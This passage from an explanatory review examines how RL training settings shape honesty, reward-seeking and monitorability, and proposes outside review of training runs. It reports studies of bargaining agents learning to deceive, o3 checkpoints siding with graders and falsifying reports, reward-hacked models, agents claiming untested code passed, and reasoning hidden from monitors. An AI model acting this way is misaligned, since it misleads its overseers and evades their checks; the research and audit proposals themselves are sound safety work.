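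The loss may not explain the whole gap. An appendix labels the CISPO seller run "largebatch", which suggests that its batch size also differed. The researchers picked each checkpoint by its validation reward, so the two sellers may have trained for different lengths of time. They also report a direct comparison between the two buyers but not between the two sellers, which they tested against the untrained model.

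There was also a side experiment on the buyer. In the main runs, the program replaced each reward with its rank in the group before computing advantages. Suppose four rollouts earn 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.90. Ordinary GRPO normalization gives advantages of −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and +1.73, so the update discourages the first three about equally. Ranking them first gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the update reinforces the third rollout because it earned 0.01 more than the second.

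Without the ranking step, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, while its price advantage shrank by only about an eighth. The GRPO buyer's loss of honesty fell only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30. Ranking is a way to stabilize training, much like dividing by the reward spread. If the result holds up in repeated runs, a setting that engineers choose for stability can affect honesty far more than it affects profit.

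Models with equal honesty scores can also use different strategies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and let the agents exchange only offers. Against a seller who didn't know the buyer's limit, the CISPO buyer's average price rose from 22% of the gap below the midpoint to 1% below, so nearly all of its advantage had depended on its messages. The GRPO buyer's average stayed at 15% below. Each average covers at most 80 negotiations, and both buyers relied on their messages when both sides knew both limits, so these results only hint at a difference in strategy.

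Honesty fell even though all the runs included a small KL penalty. A small penalty therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep its earlier habits, although a stronger one might have preserved more of them. The experiment tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, with its written reasoning switched off.

### Measuring reward-seeking during a training run

The evidence is stronger that RL itself can change how a model treats its grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from good behaviour alone, because it depends on why a model acts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its grader and check whether the model's actions change to match.

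They make two copies of a model and train each on synthetic articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and a developer that prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

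where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the code shows feature $f$ (here, list comprehensions) rather than its opposite. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature and $D_{\neg f}$ that the developer prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the developer instead would have a negative gap.

The test is informative because it sets two authorities against each other. A model given only text saying that graders like comprehensions might write them because it inferred that users like them too, or because the text mentioned them so often.

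Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. The gaps stayed small when they set the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) against one another. The change therefore seems specific to graders, although the late checkpoints may also have understood the documents about graders better.

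The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds the task requires it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. Which of these a copy had learned made a large difference to the late checkpoint but little to the early one. A model like the late checkpoint could pass an honesty test because it thinks honesty is being graded, then behave differently when it thinks the grader rewards something else.

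To check that the measure works, the researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. One, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a mean grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the hacking less deeply.

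This is evidence that learning to hack rewards can spread into a wider sensitivity to graders, though the degree varies. Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model can learn one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without taking the grader into account, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

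None of these comparisons varied the training infrastructure. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much RL they received, and the Redwood models differ from their originals in what they learned to do. A longer run also accumulates more of every side effect described so far, from clipping bias to engine mismatch, so comparing checkpoints of one run can't separate these side effects from the effect of the reward.

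RL does not always produce the trend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The result is still evidence that training on problems with checkable answers does not automatically produce reward-seeking. Researchers could also use the published checkpoints to repeat the RL stage with one setting changed and measure the grader gap each time.

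### How a trait spreads when the reward ignores it

RL can make a behaviour more common even if the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta T=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

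Here $s$ scores how strongly a response shows the trait, and $T$ is the average score over the policy's responses. The weight $\omega$ is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before the update. The covariance is positive if the update favours responses that show more of the trait, whatever the reason. The second term measures how the score of a fixed response changes. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

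For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance reduces to

$$\Delta T=p(1-p)(\bar\omega_1-\bar\omega_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of responses with the trait, and $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average weights of responses with and without it. Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user. If an update makes these 9% more likely on average and all others 1% less likely, the share rises by $0.1\times0.9\times0.10=0.9$ points, to 10.9%. If no response has the trait, $p$ is zero and selection can't increase it.

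Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait spread if it was more common among good actions and declined if it was more common among bad ones.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO-style updates. Each prompt included a hint from the user that was correct 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. To measure sycophancy, they showed the model the same question with two different wrong hints and recorded how far its answers followed the hint. The equation closely accounted for the measured changes over 100 updates.

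This is less of a prediction than it sounds, because the equation is an identity that must hold if the measurements are perfect, and $\omega$ is known only after the update. The experiment shows that researchers can estimate the terms from a sample of responses. That may be much harder for long reasoning, because $\omega$ is a ratio for the whole response, and such ratios vary enormously when responses are thousands of tokens long. Still, researchers can use the equation to ask which part of the training is responsible for a change in a trait.

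Batch mix enters through $\omega$, because each update adds up the contributions of all the tasks in the batch. For a small, plain gradient step of size $\eta$ and a trait that readers can judge from the text, the equation gives approximately

$$\Delta T\approx\eta\sum_k w_k\,c_k,\qquad c_k=\nabla_\theta T\cdot g_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of task $k$ in the batch and $g_k$ is its average gradient. The number $c_k$ is positive if training on that task alone would make the trait more common.

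Suppose the trait is taking shortcuts. A batch of only quick coding tasks with weak tests would raise it by 0.2 points per step, and a batch of only slow tasks with thorough tests would lower it by 0.3. If the two kinds of task have equal weight, shortcut-taking falls by 0.05 points per step. If the trainer discards so many slow rollouts that quick tasks make up 70% of the weight, shortcut-taking rises by 0.05. The prompts, the rewards and the model are the same in both cases. Filtering out groups with uniform rewards would not have this effect by itself.

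Length normalization can change the weights within a task in the same way, because GRPO's averaging favours short correct answers. If those answers more often leave out a warning or a second check, the model can learn to leave these out as it learns to be brief. These effects follow from the equation, and their size in a real training run is unknown.

### Why varied tasks could favour reward-seeking

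The Price equation describes how a trait spreads but doesn't explain why reward-seeking in particular would be more common among successful responses. The blog post *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of how this could happen. In each rollout in a training environment, the model either reasons about how to earn reward or relies on a local skill, such as a habit that works for one kind of puzzle. Both approaches improve with practice, and each gets practice in proportion to how often the model uses it.

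In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy if it works better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments can favor it, because working out what a grader rewards is useful in all of them and practice in one can help in the others, while a trick for one puzzle may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking transfers well enough, it becomes dominant above a critical number of environments. The rarer it is at the start, the higher that number, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

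Apollo Research wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research tested the framework across RL pipelines and presents it as a way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Such measurements could test claims like the toy model's about varied tasks.

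Tasks add variety to training only if they reach the update. If an efficiency choice makes a trainer keep losing its slowest tasks, the model trains on fewer environments than the configuration file lists, which makes reward-seeking less likely in the toy model. But if the remaining tasks have graders that are easier to exploit, reward-seeking gains a larger advantage in each of them. The theory can't show which effect is larger without measurements of both.

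The toy model also assumes that getting better at the task does not make reward-seeking more effective, and that every rollout falls cleanly into one of two types. Its author calls both assumptions unrealistic. A commenter on the post objected that reward-seeking may depend on skill at the particular task, since knowing what a grader rewards is little use to a model that can't do the task. In that case, training might just improve the skill. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with graders, so varied training could favour many harmless abilities.

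A behaviour also has to occur before the reward can act on it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates. Temperature, top-p and clipping all affect exploration, so they could determine whether a rare strategy becomes established. For a given advantage, a yes/no trait spreads at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that have it. A trait found in 1% of responses (0.0099) therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them (0.25). Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before RL affects the result, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its toy model.

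A low temperature may keep a model from discovering an exploit, but also from discovering an honest method that works just as well.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Some efficiency choices affect whether the model's text is readable, as the repetitive output in *QaRL* and the gibberish in *DAPO*'s long responses showed. Monitoring depends more on whether readable reasoning also reveals what is driving the model's actions.

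A user asked a late checkpoint in the o3 run for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4, so anyone reading its reasoning would see the problem. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that what it writes often doesn't match its final action, so they measure actions.

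They also cite a check that doesn't rely on written reasoning. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. This doesn't prove that the model acted on that awareness.

The bargaining agents had no written reasoning, but they show how a monitor that reads only an agent's messages can miss a change in its behavior. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the untrained model and the version trained with CISPO against itself wrote almost the same bland pleasantries, but the trained version's offers went past the other side's limit.

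Pressure to be brief could make this worse. Under *DAPO*'s graded penalty, 200 extra tokens in the last stretch before the limit reduce the reward by about 0.05 points, while a correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one. If thinking about the grader helps the model get a higher score, the penalty is trivial. But suppose the model has already learned an exploit, so that all eight rollouts in a group get full marks for correctness, and four of them use those 200 extra tokens to explain it. The rewards then differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the reward spread turns that difference into advantages of −1 for the rollouts that explain the exploit and +1 for the others.

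Length pressure may therefore be weak while a model is discovering an exploit and strong once the exploit works every time. It would also be strong on an honest explanation that the model no longer needs. With a plain token limit, the pressure affects only prompts where some responses exceed the limit.

A tight enough limit on length might instead make a model less likely to seek reward. *Physics of RL* assumes that training has no length penalty, because a penalty would discourage reasoning about reward. Shorter reasoning is also easier to check in full, and a person could realistically read a whole answer of about 2,000 tokens.

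The grader gap could show whether brevity removes reward-seeking or only the words that reveal it, because the gap doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives. Accuracy and length can't show this. If a stricter limit left the gap unchanged while mentions of the grader disappeared, the limit would have made the model harder to monitor without making it safer.

### The case that rewards matter more

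Even given this evidence, developers should arguably worry about rewards and environments first. In the bargaining study, rewarding the buyer for profit reduced its honesty by about 0.35 points under either loss, while switching losses changed it by 0.013. Redwood's training raised the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b by 53 points. If a test can't be exploited, training won't reinforce an exploit of it, whatever the clipping range or staleness limit. Exact on-policy training will still teach deception efficiently if the reward favors it.

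This argument is probably right about where most of the pressure comes from, but it is weaker for behaviour that the reward leaves open. When many responses earn the same reward, side effects of the algorithm can influence which ones the model learns to produce. The experiments with random rewards are the extreme case, though researchers still dispute what caused the gains. In mathematics training, the reward mostly doesn't depend on tone, caution or how readable the reasoning is.

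The seller results also make it too early to call the settings negligible. Honesty fell 0.28 points more under CISPO than under GRPO, a difference almost two thirds as large as the entire loss under GRPO. Batch size or the choice of checkpoint may explain all of this difference, but those are training settings too, so anyone who dismisses the settings would still have to explain why agents with the same reward differed so much in honesty.

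The evidence is thinnest for the choices that save the most time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the same KL penalty with both losses, and Højmark and colleagues followed a single o3 run, so neither study can show how stale rollouts, mismatched engines, a token limit or a missing KL penalty would affect honesty or reward-seeking. A better experiment would vary the reward and the setting together. Researchers could train the same starting model in four runs, using tests it can or can't exploit and rollouts that are fresh or several updates old, and repeat each run with different random seeds. The skeptic would have a strong case if staleness made no difference on either set of tests. But if it changed how often the model exploited the weak tests, or how often its reasoning disclosed this, the reward alone would not explain what the model had learned.

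## How a training run could be reviewed

Evaluations of a finished model can measure how often it exploits weak tests or misreports its work, but they can't show which training setting caused these behaviors. The final weights combine the effects of the reward, the task mix, numerical errors and any later fine-tuning.

The reasoning behind a model's behavior may also disappear from its output before training ends. While a model is still learning what its grader rewards, it may write out its reasoning about this. Once it has learned the behavior, it may stop doing so, especially if training penalizes length. A developer who tests only the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) then sees the behavior without the reasoning that explained it.

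The training history matters less when a behavior is easy to provoke. If thousands of varied attempts fail to make the finished model leak a password, the developer doesn't need to know whether an earlier checkpoint would have leaked it. The history matters more when a behavior is rare or hidden, or when the developer wants to know what to change in the next run.

### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outside organizations should examine how developers train frontier models, as well as test the results. The main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and hides this from them. Tests of the final checkpoint would miss scheming if the model is good at judging when it can misbehave unnoticed and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations.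 Apollo Research thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. If a model hid its scheming equally well throughout training, examining the run wouldn't help either.

The proposal covers only the detection of scheming, but the same records could also help reviewers trace the side effects of efficiency choices at each of the proposal's three levels of access.

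| Level | What the assessor examines | What it could show about an efficiency choice |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | saved versions of the model and their written reasoning | when a behavior appeared or disappeared |
| Data inspections | fine-tuning data, environments, reward models and rollouts | whether training rewarded the behavior |
| Process reviews | the developer's decisions and the reasons for them | whether a setting changed shortly before the behavior did |

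The developer can run a fixed set of tests on the checkpoints and return the results, or let the assessor query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the assessor can follow up on surprising results. But neither method can show whether the model behaved the same way on its training tasks, where a high reward would have reinforced the behavior.

Data inspections can show how strongly training reinforced a rollout, but only if the assessor knows the training settings. The relevant settings Apollo Research names include the RL objective, group size, batch size, clipping and whether the developer filters out bad rollouts or gives them a low reward. Under GRPO, for example, a rollout that earns the only reward in its group by exploiting a faulty test gets more than twice the advantage in a group of 16 that it would get in a group of 4, but it contributes nothing to training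 if the developer filters it out.

Process reviews cover what the developer did when something went wrong. If a model starts exploiting a grader, for example, the developer can fix the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add fine-tuning data to overwrite the behavior. Each response may be reasonable, but a developer who keeps intervening until the warning signs stop may end up with a model that still has the problem and no longer shows the signs. Apollo Research worries most about interventions on written reasoning, because repeatedly training a model on nicer-looking reasoning becomes hard to distinguish from penalizing the suspicious reasoning directly.

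Efficiency changes belong in the same record. An engineer who tightens a staleness limit to stabilize a run may see the change as routine maintenance, and a safety team may never hear about it.

### Secrecy, cost and expertise

Developers have commercial reasons to keep this information secret. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. An assessor can remember a few sentences, so the usual protection for the second kind is a non-disclosure agreement. Most RL settings are of this second kind, such as a group size of 16, an upper clipping limit of 1.28 or a maximum lag of 2.

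Apollo Research cites precedents such as financial auditors, who see confidential company information, and chip factories, which handle the designs of competing clients. It suggests starting with an outdated run, or with only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave differently. An assessor could also send the developer instructions for a grading model and receive only the scores.

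Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. The assessment did not examine a training run, but a review of one would probably face similar redactions, because RL settings could also help competitors.

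Apollo Research is fairly optimistic about the burden of such reviews, because assessors can work while training continues, whereas tests of the final model delay its release. Time before release is already short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

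This optimism applies to examining a run that the developer would have carried out anyway. To find out what a setting caused, the developer has to train again with that setting changed. Seven choices with two options each give 128 combinations, before any repeats. A standard statistical design can estimate the average effect of each choice from eight runs, but it can't separate that effect from the joint effect of two other choices. This is a serious drawback because such joint effects occur. CISPO collapsed when the data were very old, and a low temperature raised or lowered entropy depending on how unfinished answers were counted. Reviewing one change at a time, within the recipe that will use it, is more practical.

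Developers also know their own systems better than any outsider could. Apollo Research accepts this, but argues that developers mostly investigate problems that hurt the product, and a well-hidden problem may not hurt it. Outside assessors could also learn from several developers' runs. Apollo Research intends to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about incentives also applies to efficiency choices. Engineers will notice if a faster recipe lowers the coding score, but may not notice if it makes the model less honest. The developer's engineers are best placed to run the comparison, and an outsider could check which behaviors they measure and how much change they accept.

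Assessors have no agreed tests for scheming yet. Nobody has seen a model that schemes competently emerge in a real training run, so even an assessor with full access wouldn't know whether the tests work. Developers have little reason to give access to assessors who lack proven methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Methods for reviewing efficiency choices may be easier to develop, because an assessor can compare two versions of a run without recognizing scheming.

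### A worked review of one change

The developer, the rule and the results in this example are invented. A developer trains a coding agent asynchronously and wants to discard every rollout that spans more than four weight updates, because this would shorten the average training step.

The reviewers first work out what the rule should do in theory. Let $F$ be the set of rollouts that finish in time and $\bar R_F$ their average reward. If the program leaves discarded rollouts out of both the loss and the group average, then for fresh data and large groups, ignoring clipping and the division by reward spread, the average update is

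$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\bar R_F)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\;\big|\;o\in F\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid o\in F\big]$$

In this run, the developer plans to leave out rollouts that don't finish in time, so the model learns to do well in the ones that do. It gets no direct reward for being quick, but training neither reinforces slow, careful work nor penalizes slow failures. If the program instead counted slow rollouts as failures, training would push the model to be quick, so the reviewers need to know which method the developer plans to use.

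Next, the developer tries the rule and logs every rollout that starts. Each entry records the task, the first and last weight versions, the number of tokens and turns, the time spent waiting for tools, the reward, and whether the rollout was used, discarded, cut off or lost in a crash. Discarded rollouts normally have no reward, so the system finishes and scores a random tenth of them without training on them. After 100,000 rollouts, the developer sees a clear difference in the log.

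| | Used for training | Discarded as slow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rollouts | 92% | 8% |
| Solved the task | 55% | 62% |
| Ran the full test suite | 30% | 65% |
| Reported passing tests without running them | 4% | 1% |

Of all rollouts, 32.8% ran the full test suite, compared with 30% in the training data. The gap is small, but it could affect every update, so the developer then runs a controlled comparison.

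The developer trains three versions from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, rewards and hardware. One keeps every rollout, one discards the slow ones, and one discards 8% at random. The random version shows whether losing any 8% of the rollouts has the same effect as losing the slow ones. In the two versions that keep slow rollouts, the trainer waits whenever a rollout is about to become more than four updates old. Otherwise these versions would train on staler data, and the comparison would mix the effect of staleness with the effect of discarding rollouts. If the developer has bit-identical training and inference engines, using them would also rule out training-inference mismatch.

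Each run lasts at least 300 updates, because several collapses in published experiments began only after 100 to 280 updates. The developer compares the versions after equal numbers of updates and again at equal task scores. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, since rollouts finish in a different order each time.

The reviewers then test the models on tasks from outside the training set, with generous time limits. They measure:

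- how often the agent claims that tests passed when they failed or never ran
- how often it runs a slow test suite before finishing
- how often it exploits deliberately weak tests, and whether its written reasoning mentions this
- how much its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards
- how often it succeeds at tasks that need long work.

Detecting a change in a rare behavior takes many test episodes. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, a reviewer needs about 2,300 episodes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, before allowing for differences between runs.

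The developer also has to decide in advance what result would block the rule. Suppose it will accept an increase of less than 2 percentage points in the rate of false claims about tests, compared with the version that keeps everything. It approves the rule only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below 2 points. If the rate has a standard deviation of 1 point across repeated runs of the same version, four runs per version give an interval of about ±1.7 points.

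| Measured rise in false claims | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | −1.6 to 1.8 | approve, if the other measures are also acceptable |
| 1.0 points | −0.7 to 2.7 | do more runs before deciding |
| 4.0 points | 2.3 to 5.7 | block |

A rise of 1.0 points would not be statistically significant, but this would not show that the rule is safe, because the interval would still include a rise larger than the developer is willing to accept. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the developer would need nine runs per version to approve the rule even if the measured rise were zero.

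If the rise is 4.0 points and the version with random discarding shows no rise, the loss of slow rollouts is the likely cause. The developer could then start the slowest tasks earlier or carry unfinished rollouts over to the next step. If the version with random discarding shows the same rise, the cause is more likely something both versions share, such as smaller groups.

Twelve training runs are expensive, so the developer would probably use a smaller model and then check the result with one pair of runs at full size. An outside assessor could test the finished models under neutral labels, without knowing the rule or which model used it. This would protect the developer's secrets and keep the assessor's expectations from influencing the results.

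### What developers disclose about their settings

Technical reports on models with downloadable weights can be detailed, as DeepSeek's and Upstage's are about batch composition. But nearly half of the reports and recipes that Wang and colleagues surveyed did not give the sampler settings used in training. Developers also tend to describe a setting without showing the effect of changing it.

Developers that keep their weights private have more reason to withhold such details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't fully publish. Instead, Anthropic gives outside evaluators access to internal information, and the evaluators publish their conclusions.

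A developer can still report what happened during training without revealing its settings, as Anthropic did with its figure for grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. Such a figure is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether the task mix, the loss or a length penalty contributed to the behavior. System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, could add a short list of the RL settings that changed since the previous model and the behaviors tested after each change.

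### Rules and commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company (called xAI or SpaceX in reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check that the controls work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

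*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments don't mention RL settings or paired training runs, and they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could include a log of training changes in its standards, but the commitments don't require one.

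Anthropic's own commitment covers more of the training process. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with such access could, in principle, read configuration files and ask why a rule had changed. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what information these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

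*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei calls this an early outline. Embedded evaluators are the most likely of the five to learn about a new clipping limit or discarding rule, but only if the eventual law gives them access to training records.

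Government vetting comes after developers have made most of the training decisions. According to Newsday, a June 2026 executive order lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap. Evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints, and at the fullest level they would also learn what the training data contained and how the developer selected it. The proposed lists of what to share include sampling settings for the deployed model, but not group size, clipping, staleness limits or the treatment of discarded rollouts. An evaluator could therefore receive everything listed without learning that the developer began discarding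 slow rollouts halfway through training.
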